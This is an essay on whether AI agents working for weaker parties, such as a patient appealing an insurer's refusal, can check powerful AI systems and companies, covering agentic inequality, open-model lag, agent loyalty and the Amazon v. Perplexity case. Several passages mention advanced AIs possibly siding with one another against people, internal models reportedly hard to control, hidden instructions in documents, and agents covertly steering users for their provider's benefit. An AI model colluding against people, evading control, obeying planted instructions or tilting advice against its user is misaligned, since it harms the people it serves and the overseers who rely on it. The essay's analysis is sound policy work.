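# Can AI agents working for weaker parties keep powerful AI systems in check?

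## What it would mean for AI agents to check other AI systems

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions such as searching records, sending messages or placing orders, whereas a chatbot only holds a conversation. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Companies, public bodies and private individuals now use agents, and some use them to deal with one another.

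Many of those dealings are unequal. A weaker party is a person or group with less money, information, computing power or AI capability than the party it faces. A regional hospital, for example, is weaker than a large AI company it negotiates with but stronger than a patient it bills. Some writers on AI hope that weaker parties could use their own agents to make powerful AI systems, and the companies and governments that run them, behave decently. But a weak agent may not be able to restrain a strong one.

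A check is anything that makes a powerful party's harmful conduct less likely to succeed or more damaging to that party. An auditor who catches one fraud in ten is a weak check, but still a check, because fraudsters have to consider the risk of being caught. A balance of power requires much more: no party can dominate, because the others can resist it, alone or together. A town with auditors, courts and a free press has checks, but it lacks a balance of power if it has one employer that nobody can safely oppose.

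Suppose a doctor orders a scan for a patient, and the insurer's AI system refuses to pay for it. The patient contests the refusal with an AI agent that runs on a phone and costs a few dollars a month. The agent reads the policy, finds the clause that seems to cover the scan, and writes the appeal. The insurer's system has a more capable model, the records of millions of earlier claims, and as much computing time as the insurer is willing to buy. Both sides may be renting their models from the same AI company.

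### Three jobs for a check

The patient's assistant could do three different things. It could protect the patient in this one case by getting the scan paid for. It could expose misconduct, for example by finding that the insurer's system refuses every scan of this type without reading the doctor's notes, and reporting this to somebody who can act on it. Or it could help limit power, so that neither the insurer nor the AI company behind it can dictate terms to everybody.

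An agent can succeed at one of these jobs and fail at the others. Suppose the insurer pays whenever a patient appeals competently. The assistant has then protected its own patient, but the insurer continues the practice against everyone who does not appeal. The practice may also become harder to spot, because the people best able to document it stop once they are paid. An assistant can also help expose the practice without protecting its patient, since many failed appeals may prove the pattern to a regulator two years after the patient needed the scan.

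Limiting power is even less closely tied to whether patients win. If ten insurers of equal size all used systems that refused the same scan, no insurer would dominate the market, but the patient would still lose. If a single AI company supplied every patient with an excellent assistant, patients could win thousands of appeals and the insurers' misconduct could come to light, but the AI company would then be involved in every medical dispute in the country and have more power than any insurer ever had.

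The jobs also call for different evidence. To learn whether an agent protects its principal, a researcher can compare what principals get with the agent and without it. To learn how well an agent exposes misconduct, a researcher can measure the share of real misconduct it finds and the number of false accusations it makes. Whether the strongest party's power has limits depends on what the other parties could do if it stopped cooperating. Counting the disputes that agents win can't settle that, and people may not find out until it happens.

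### Two readings of "AI systems as a class"

The broader hope is that agents can keep AI systems in general in check, not just one insurer's system. This can mean that AI systems restrain each other, so that if one tries to seize money, computers or political influence, the others can stop it. It can also mean that people restrain AI systems as a group, so that they can still refuse them, correct them or switch them off, whatever the systems do among themselves.

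A balance of power among AI systems could restrain each of them without helping people. The European powers of the late nineteenth century watched one another closely enough that none could dominate the continent, while they divided most of Africa among themselves. In the medical case, the agents of insurers, hospitals and drug makers might hold one another to a stalemate that leaves patients worse off. This could happen without a conspiracy, simply because none of the capable agents works for patients. A darker and disputed worry is that advanced AIs would side with one another against people.

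The reverse can also happen. A government that could legally and technically shut down any AI system would restrain AI systems on behalf of people even if the systems did not balance one another, though people would then have to worry about the government.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes democracy as depending on the government's goals staying in line with the people's, which checks and balances exist to ensure. The paper adds that those in power can instead restrict what people may say or do until the people fit the government, and that this could get worse if rulers have better access to AI than their subjects. We therefore can't learn much about people's position just by counting rival AI systems. We also need to know which of them answer to people, and what would happen to the others if those systems stopped answering to people.

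### Where the idea comes from

The political theory is much older than computing. In *The Federalist 51*, Madison (1788) asked how a constitution could keep the branches of a government from encroaching on one another. (Hamilton also claimed the essay, but its modern editors credit Madison on internal evidence.) He thought written limits would not be enough, so the branches had to restrain each other. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and the people in each branch needed both the constitutional means and the personal motives to resist the others.

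The conditions he attached are less famous. Each branch should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the other branches, and should depend on those branches as little as possible for their pay. Judges who relied on the legislature for their salaries would be independent in name only. The patient's assistant has a similar problem if its maker earns far more from the insurer than from the patient.

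Madison also wrote that it is not possible to give each branch of government an equal power of self-defence, and that in a republic the legislature will be the strongest. He proposed dividing the legislature into houses that are elected in different ways and act on different principles, and strengthening the executive. He doubted the seemingly natural way to strengthen it, an absolute veto, because the executive might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested instead some connection between the executive and the weaker house of the legislature.

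Madison also saw a danger outside the branches of government, that one part of society would oppress another. He thought a guardian independent of society would be unreliable protection, since it might side with the oppressor. He relied instead on society having so many separate interests that an unjust majority would seldom form.

How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. In Madison's republic, all authority came from the people. He called the government's dependence on them the primary control on it, and rivalry within the government an auxiliary precaution. Rival AI systems could serve as an auxiliary precaution, but whether there is also a primary control depends on who controls those systems.

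A version of this idea helped to launch OpenAI, which became one of the leading AI companies. In December 2015, it introduced itself as a non-profit laboratory that wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and as broadly and evenly distributed as possible (OpenAI, 2015). The original press release included the words "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's site omits "safely". Conn (2015) reproduced the original the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also quoted the original wording.

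Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-chairs, explained the reasoning best in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Levy asked whether an open laboratory might empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He feared one AI vastly stronger than everything else, with nothing to counteract it. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account in which the founders weighed the same choice over dinner and preferred many competing systems to a few under corporate control. Relying on many AIs can work only if most people who have AI mean well, their systems are close enough in strength to the bad actor's for their greater number to matter, and they can act in time.

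The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted the interview at length in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) to attack it. He set Dr. Evil aside and described a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he trusts it, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves time. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a lead. Alexander argued that publishing everything destroys this lead, because Dr. Amoral can download Dr. Good's work and switch it on, so the least careful developer sets the pace for everyone.

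Alexander had two more objections, both about the balance itself. The first was the possibility of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in ability. His example was an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, by 1 February. Giving everyone an AI would then help for hardly any time. The second was that people who talk about who will "use" a powerful AI assume its owner can control it. He granted that if progress is slow and control is easy, the world will probably get many roughly equal systems, and OpenAI's plan then makes the most sense. The disagreement was mostly about speed and control, and much less about whether rivals can restrain one another in principle.

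Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, pointed Musk to the essay in correspondence that Internal Tech Emails has published. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the concern it raised and wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. In the same passage, which OpenAI has since published, he explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit. That is a smaller promise than the one in the interview. Altman's argument that many AIs could stop a bad one requires people to have AIs under their own control, not only a share in the benefits.

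Alexander has since softened his position, and in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) he described himself as neutral about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. His earlier objection assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could become a leading laboratory. He had not accounted for the role of computing power and training, and people who download a model today can use it but cannot improve on it. That makes Dr. Amoral less dangerous, but it also weakens the founders' hope, because a free copy of a model does not make its holder equal to a company that can train the next one.

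David Brin, a novelist and a physicist by training, proposed a fuller scheme based on rivalry between AIs in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (WIRED, 2023). He argued that only competition among elites, in arenas such as courts, markets and science, has ever restrained powerful humans, and that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating. He therefore proposed pushing AI systems to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would keep an identifying "Soul Kernel" in a specific piece of computer memory, where customers and rivals could verify it, and everyone would refuse to do business with an AI that failed the test. AIs that reported other AIs' misdeeds would earn rewards such as more memory or processing power.

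Brin admitted that he did not know whether this would work, and he left the courts and procedures for others to design. The scheme also needs rough equality, which weaker parties lack, and AIs below a certain level of ability would need a higher-ranked one to vouch for them. If successful informers earn more processing power, any equality may not last. In a later post, Brin (2026) imagined the dominant AIs choosing to preserve a wide enough variety of AIs to check each other, which would leave people dependent on that choice.

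*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) starts from institutions instead. Its proposals include oversight bodies with subpoena power, and public AI infrastructure that would give states and people their own AI capabilities so they don't depend entirely on systems controlled by companies. This is close to Madison's advice to fortify the weak. Unlike Brin, the paper argues that distributed systems cope badly with systemic shocks, and that stability comes mainly from central functions that prevent dangerous concentrations of power.

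### The parts of a working check

A check by AI agents has several parts, and each can fail on its own. Not every job needs all of them. A patient who only wants the scan doesn't need a regulator if the insurer relents, but limiting the insurer's power may require nearly all of the parts.

- Access: the patient must have an agent, a good enough one, and the computing time to run it. Agentic inequality is the name for the differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number.
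- Loyalty: the assistant must work for the patient even where the company that provides it would gain from something else.
- Bargaining: if the insurer's system offers to pay half, the assistant has to know whether to accept, and must not give away how badly the patient needs the money.
- Detection: somebody has to notice when a more capable system misstates the policy or hides its real grounds for refusing.
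- Debate: where the patient cannot follow the dispute, two strong systems might argue opposite sides before a less capable judge. This helps only if the judge tends to side with the one that is right.
- Rivalry among providers: a patient who can tell a bad assistant from a good one, and can switch, gives the makers a reason to serve patients well.
- Defence: the assistant reads documents that the insurer sends, and must withstand any instructions hidden in them as well as outright break-ins.
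- Pooling: one patient sees one refusal, while thousands of assistants that share what they see could find a pattern or bargain as a group.
- Independence: the agents that watch must not be in league with the systems they watch, or blind to the same things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 count in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the use that businesses make of language models through programming interfaces, and warns that failures in these services could strike many companies at once.
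- Enforcement: a reviewer, regulator or court must receive the complaint and be able to make the insurer pay for ignoring it.

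## Who gets an agent, how good it is and how many they can run

A patient with no agent, or with a far worse one than the insurer's, is at a disadvantage in a dispute with the insurer. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of such differences, which it divides into availability, quality and quantity.

An agent is structurally available to a person if someone offers it where they live, the law allows it and the infrastructure to run it exists. It is accessible if they can also afford it, operate it and use it in a language they know. A person with access to a model may still lack a working agent, because the model needs software that lets it plan and call other programs, and only a few providers supply good versions of that software.

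An agent's quality covers its core intelligence (knowledge and reasoning), speed, reliability, use of tools, and disposition. An aggressive disposition may help in a negotiation but do harm at a help desk. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality. Intelligence limits how difficult a task an agent can handle, and tool use determines whether it can file an appeal or only suggest how to write one.

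Quantity is the number of agents someone can run. Ten agents can try ten lines of argument at once, and several weaker agents can sometimes beat one better agent. However, each additional near-copy of the same agent adds less.

Earlier technologies also reached the rich first, but Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ because they are delegates, not tools. A better spreadsheet makes an accountant faster, but the firm still has only as many accountants as it can hire, whereas someone with agents can direct a workforce that grows with their computing budget. Agents also compete directly with each other. If a patient's agent argues with an insurer's agent, the difference between the two can decide the case without any person reading the file.

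Some studies of individual firms found that AI tools helped the least experienced staff most. Those studies looked at people using a tool, and Sharp and colleagues doubt that the levelling effect would last once agents run whole workflows with little human input. Their paper is a framework with projections, and they say the field still lacks basic measurements, such as how many agents people run at each income level and how well free agents perform compared with premium ones.

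### Falling prices and open models

The price of any given level of ability has fallen fast. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the lowest price for a model about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months, halving about every seven and a half months. In November 2026 Meta released a model for repetitive agent work that costs $0.10 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Tokens are the word fragments by which AI companies bill. Google has a free tier for one of its newest models.

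The best models cost much more. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's top public model, Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens, 80 times the price of Meta's. Prices can also rise. In August the Chinese company DeepSeek more than doubled its output price, then cut prices again in October.

Open-weight models also narrow the gap, because their developers can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. How far they trail the best closed models depends on how the lag is measured. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the average lag at four months, up from three in October 2025. It took the best open model on each day since January and counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to score higher than the closed one, the lag grew to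 six months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, based on a different index. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

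Both estimates may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. A likely reason is that developers of open models train harder towards the public tests. Part of the difference could be an artefact, since testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly.

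The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months on cyber tasks. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched in September, on a financial research benchmark. But on expert-graded professional work, which is closer to a medical appeal, Mozilla found that the earlier Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means Claude should win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons.

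Even a free model needs hardware to run on. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on one server scores ten index points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 below. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. So somebody who runs a model at home may be closer to a year behind than four months. Most people would instead rent an open model from a hosting company, which is cheap but makes them dependent on a provider again.

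### What four months means

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, an agent that is four months behind can handle tasks half as long as the stronger agent can. In general, an agent that is L months behind can handle tasks 2^(−L/D) times as long, where D is the doubling time in months. With a four-month doubling time, that is 59% as long for a three-month lag, 21% for nine months and about 13% for a full year.

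This calculation is only illustrative because it combines two different measures. The lag comes from indices of benchmark scores. The doubling time comes from METR, an organisation that records how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI agent succeeds at in half of its attempts. A model could be four months behind on one measure and two or eight months behind on the other.

Mozilla avoided some of this problem by taking both numbers from METR's data. It estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, which implies that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. That is close to the illustrative factor of two, though Mozilla calls its method a simplified reproduction. It also found that task length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if that continued.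 The LessWrong analysis instead found that the gap has grown since January 2025.

A gap of this size matters only for some tasks. If both agents can handle tasks that take an expert six hours, and the patient's appeal would take an expert three, the patient loses nothing by using the cheaper agent. If the case requires searching years of claims for a hidden pattern, the weaker agent may fail where the stronger one succeeds. But in a direct contest, the gap can matter even when both agents are competent, as it does in bargaining.

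### What money buys

The simplest way to buy an advantage is to pay for a better tier. Anthropic sells a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to two and a half times as fast for twice the price. Those who spend more can buy more attempts at a hard problem, and there is an unusually clear record of what extra attempts achieve in mathematics.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) presented a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main catalogue of such problems, chose them for difficulty and significance. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none with the same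 budget.

Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch stresses that the five are not a benchmark score, because the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol.

Spending eleven times as much therefore went with solving two and a half times as many problems. Astra solved each of the three additional problems in an attempt that cost between $363 and $1,384, above the $300 limit. All 14 successful attempts together cost less than $5,400. Nearly all the rest of the money went on failed attempts, including 172 on problems that Astra never solved. Someone who knew in advance which problems Astra could solve could have got the same five results for a few thousand dollars. The large budget made it possible to get them without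 that knowledge.

Results in mathematics may overstate how well this strategy works elsewhere, because Lean can easily pick out the one correct proof among many failures. A patient who paid for a hundred draft appeals would still have to work out which was best. Repeated attempts should help a rich party most where success is easy to recognise, such as when searching records for a contradiction or software for a flaw.

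Large organisations have advantages besides money. Companies that own data, such as the insurer's claims records, can use it to improve their agents, attract more customers and collect still more data. Companies that run websites can also block other people's agents. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) describe how platforms do this through terms of service, technical barriers and lawsuits, often without telling the user, in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. They see a rule forming in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, under which an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. A company could then decide whether its customers may send an agent to deal with it, though platforms do have real grievances, such as heavy automated traffic and theft of content.

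### Models that nobody outside can buy

By 29 October 2026 people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The Next Web reported that month, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, that outsiders could not use the model that wrote the proofs, so a larger budget would not have given them access to it at that point.

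Some of these gaps close quickly. In August, Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026) quoted the policy writer Dean Ball telling anyone alarmed by the results that everybody would soon be able to use the same model. Ball was largely right, because by late November OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at the same price as Fable 5.2.

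Governments can also decide who gets a model. In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers that the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*), of whom there were about 20 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Anthropic had already taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after unveiling them, to comply with an order that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anyone relying on either model suddenly lost access. Sharp and colleagues expect people with few alternatives to depend most on agents, so such interruptions would hurt those people most.

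Most of those restrictions have since ended. OpenAI now sells a later version of Sol openly, and Fable is Anthropic's main public line. But Anthropic still offers Mythos, now at version 5.2, only to organisations it has vetted and to some enterprise customers. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model and price as Fable 5.2, but fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI also reserves a specialised cyber model for approved security customers.

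Models that the companies have not released at all may matter more. In late November unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型* (2026) relayed a report by the news site Axios, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far ahead of their public ones and that some were hard to control in tests. According to Axios, staff were debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use or open them only for certain kinds of work, but neither company had announced such a policy. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal would not make it safe.

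Unnamed sources are weak evidence of how large the lead is, but the companies have confirmed that unreleased models can do important things. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing such models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. The statement describes no immediate threat to the public and makes a fair case for testing before release, since early discovery gives defenders time to act. Early discovery also means that two companies and one government knew about the weaknesses before everyone else who relies on that cryptography. Anthropic has postponed training its next top model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* (2026). The delay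 may slow the growth of its internal lead.

Unreleased models matter most when the powerful party is the AI company itself. A regulator investigating the company, or a customer suing it, may face a system better than any they could buy. The patient in the dispute with the insurer doesn't have this problem, because the insurer can't rent an unreleased model either. The published lags leave out this advantage because they are measured from the day a closed model becomes public. If a developer's internal model were four months ahead of its public one, someone using an open model four months behind the public frontier would be eight months behind the developer. At the illustrative doubling time, their agent would handle tasks a quarter as long as the developer's could.

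### Raising the floor

Sharp and colleagues discuss a remedy called universal basic agency, under which everybody would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others had better ones or more of them. Agents would count as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever else they want from life. A government could provide the agents or subsidise private ones.

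It is at least technically possible for governments to provide people with agents. Mozilla describes how a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. But governments have a mixed record with digital services, and Sharp and colleagues warn that guaranteeing access through a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition. It would also be awkward for a citizen to rely on a state-provided agent in a dispute with the state.

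Publishing a model's weights means users don't have to depend on one supplier, and it lets many companies offer the same model cheaply. It doesn't reduce differences in computing power, expertise and data, so a large company may gain more from a free model than a household does. It also works only for models that somebody is willing to publish.

The main objection to either remedy is that a baseline gives weaker parties better agents without closing the gap with stronger ones. If every patient gets a competent agent and every insurer buys a better one, patients may write better appeals and lose as often as before. This objection is strong for contests, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but much weaker for tasks where a person only has to meet a set standard. A patient who is entitled to a scan and needs only to find the right clause and file the form on time benefits from a competent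 agent, whatever the insurer is using. Much of what people lose to large organisations is what they were owed but never claimed.

How a government defines the baseline would matter too. If it guarantees a fixed level of ability, the baseline agent falls further behind every month. It could instead promise an agent no more than four months behind the public frontier. With the illustrative four-month doubling time, that would keep the baseline agent at half the frontier level, but the gap would still grow, from six hours when the frontier is at twelve to twelve hours when it reaches twenty-four. Neither promise would limit how many agents the other side can run. Caps on agent power could address that directly, though Sharp and colleagues warn that they might hold back innovation.

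A good baseline could therefore do a lot to protect individuals in ordinary disputes, but much less to limit the power of whoever has the best models and the most computers. Weaker parties would need some advantage other than equal agents to limit that power.

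## Whether the agent serves its user

Even a capable agent can't keep a party in check if it answers to that party. Suppose the company that provides the patient's assistant earns most of its money from insurers. The insurer offers to pay half the cost of the scan, and the assistant advises the patient to accept. This may be good advice, or it may be what the company's biggest customers want. The patient would struggle to tell which, having turned to the assistant because the policy was too hard to read.

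A disloyal assistant can be worse than none, because people who trust it stop looking for the help they might otherwise have sought from a friend or a patients' charity. They may also have told it about their illness, their savings and the smallest payment they would accept.

### Whose instructions come first

Up to three parties control a commercial agent. The developer trains the model, which shapes its behaviour before anyone uses it. The deploying company builds the model into a product and gives it standing instructions, which users normally can't see. The user then makes requests. OpenAI is both the developer and the deploying company for ChatGPT, while an insurer that uses another company's model in its customer app is only the deploying company.

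Leading developers publish rules about whose instructions prevail in a conflict. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank OpenAI's own rules first, then the deploying company's instructions, then the user's. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, its Claude models should also generally trust the deploying company more than they trust users. The company may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests, and Claude should always tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. Claude should weigh harm that its own conduct could cause Anthropic, but otherwise give Anthropic's interests no special weight in its advice.

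An assistant that followed Anthropic's rules would not lie to a patient about a policy, even if the insurer told it to. But the insurer could probably tell it to discuss only the insurer's own complaints procedure, so a patient who didn't think to ask about the regulator might never hear of it. Published rules also describe what a developer intends, and training may fall short.

### Platform agents and agent advocates

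Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that most agents will favour the companies that provide them unless somebody intervenes. They are concerned with platforms, companies that stand between users and the products, services or content they want, as Amazon does in shopping and Google in search. A platform agent is controlled by such a company and acts in its interests, while an agent advocate is controlled by the user and acts only for the user.

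Some intermediaries, such as lawyers, represent one side, while others, such as matchmakers, go between two. Some only pass things along, while others decide what the two sides can do with each other. On this account, today's platforms go between both sides, act in their own interest and set the terms. eBay, for instance, prohibits its users from swapping contact details and looks for attempts to do so.

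Kapoor and colleagues expect agents to strengthen the hold platforms already have. Targeted advertising works on statistical patterns across billions of people, and any one advertisement usually fails. But an agent that has handled someone's email, shopping and bookings for years would know that person as well as a close friend does, so the company that owns it could steer them individually. People who leave purchases to an agent also stop comparing offers themselves, which makes it easier for the company to favour its own products or those of vendors who pay. Switching agents would mean losing everything the old one had learned.

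An agent that reads the web for its user also chooses what to tell the user and how to phrase it, which could change the user's beliefs over time. Kapoor and colleagues say that even opinionated autocorrect has this effect. The training that keeps an agent safe can also be used by a company to enforce its own rules on users, whether or not those rules are legitimate.

They think this is the most likely outcome because platforms already have the users, the data to train agents on, and large investments to recover. Platforms can also buy or undercut smaller rivals. Newer AI companies may not behave differently, since several of them want to become platforms.

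Agent advocates could weaken platforms in several ways. An advocate could visit a site and bring back what its user wants without the tracking and advertisements. Buyers and sellers who each had an advocate could deal with each other directly, and could more easily spot and leave a matchmaking service that cheated them. An advocate could also combine the feeds of several social networks, or run a group chat across rival messaging services, so that users could leave one service without losing touch with everyone on it. It could do much of the tedious work of organising users who share a grievance.

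Besides loyal software, all this requires infrastructure and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues want capable open models, supported by public investment, because a small company that rents a closed model depends on the developer's goodwill. They also want affordable computing power. Under their proposal, regulators would stop platforms from shutting out advocates, and people could take their data with them when they switch. Agents would carry credentials showing what they can do and who is accountable for them, and would communicate through open protocols. Independent clearinghouses would check transactions for fraud and collusion and offer redress, and public or private bodies would set technical standards for the whole system.

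One of their suggestions is that users could tell their agents to deal only with equally capable agents, which might discourage an arms race. That could work for someone buying a used car, who can choose among many sellers. But the patient has only one insurer, and can't refuse to deal with its system for being more capable than the patient's own agent.

Kapoor and colleagues admit that the plan may fail. People may prefer platform agents for convenience, just as hundreds of millions already use platforms' chatbots despite the alternatives. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed, and a company that starts by building advocates has the same profit motive as any other and may change sides. They answer that agents can work across platforms without waiting for other users to move. This is plausible, but they base both their forecast and their answer on incentives, not on measurements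 of how agents behave.

A lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity shows why an agent's independence from one platform isn't enough to ensure that it serves its user. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, and presents itself as a defender of people's right to choose their own AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, two Californians claimed in November 2026 that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even after they had switched off its access to their browsing history. They said this happened even when nobody had opened the agent. No court has ruled on the claims, and the complaint does not establish that Perplexity used the data for advertising or training.

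### Advertising and the test for a tilted answer

Advertising gives a provider a reason to serve somebody other than the user. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and prevent them from influencing ChatGPT's recommendations. That month, Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of advertising.

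A labelled advertisement next to an answer does less damage than a payment that changes the answer, because users can see the advertisement and discount it. But a company that earns money from advertisements still gains when conversations turn to things people might buy. This conflict of interest is stronger for a shop. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. A shopping agent that went straight to the cheapest suitable kettle would skip the sponsored listings that produce this income, so Amazon would lose advertising money by offering a perfectly loyal agent.

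Researchers can measure divided loyalty by giving an assistant the same request many times, with and without an instruction that favours a sponsor. Suppose an assistant recommends the more expensive of two equally good kettles in 10 out of 100 conversations, and in 40 out of 100 when its instructions name that kettle's maker as a sponsor. The sponsorship instruction has raised the rate by 30 percentage points. If the bias comes from training, there is no neutral version to compare with, but researchers can swap the brand names on otherwise identical products and check whether the recommendation changes with the name. An ordinary user sees only one answer and can't make either comparison.

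### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Even a loyal agent needs access to the websites its user wants it to use. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away, but this works only if visitors choose to respect it. Websites also look for signs that a visitor is a program, such as the user-agent string, a line of text that software sends to identify itself. Pattison and colleagues describe how many agents now operate an ordinary browser where the user is already logged in, which makes it hard for websites to tell them from people. Companies that can't keep agents out by technical means have turned to the courts.

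Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity went ahead without a user-agent string that would have revealed the agent and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a primarily criminal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity after calling the question close. An appeals court threw out the injunction on 4 August, which undercut the permission rule that Pattison and colleagues had seen forming in the case.

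The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when somebody shops with Comet. The browser runs on the user's machine. When the user asks for a product, the agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Perplexity argued that its servers never contact Amazon's, and compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't shop by itself. Amazon argued that Perplexity is responsible for what its agent does, because Perplexity's servers direct the agent and Perplexity had said that the agent behaves like an efficient human shopper.

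In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) sided with Perplexity on this point. The law punishes a person who gains unauthorised access, and he considered the agent a tool with which the user accessed Amazon. He added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

He also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had warned that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method, but he doubted that shoppers would blame Amazon much for the mistakes of an agent they had chosen. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said that the expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks and that it had since dealt with them. Amazon hadn't shown enough danger to justify an injunction, but that doesn't prove shopping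 agents are safe.

The ruling is narrow. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and whether more control over the agent would count as access. He wrote in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its customers accept. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, also distinguishes a shop's own rules from computer crime law.

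*Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (Law360) reported in August that Amazon had asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, calling the agent "uniquely reckless". The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that now relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The case is still undecided. In the latest step, on 1 December, a judge dismissed some of the amended claims but allowed those about Comet on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

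### A platform's right to refuse

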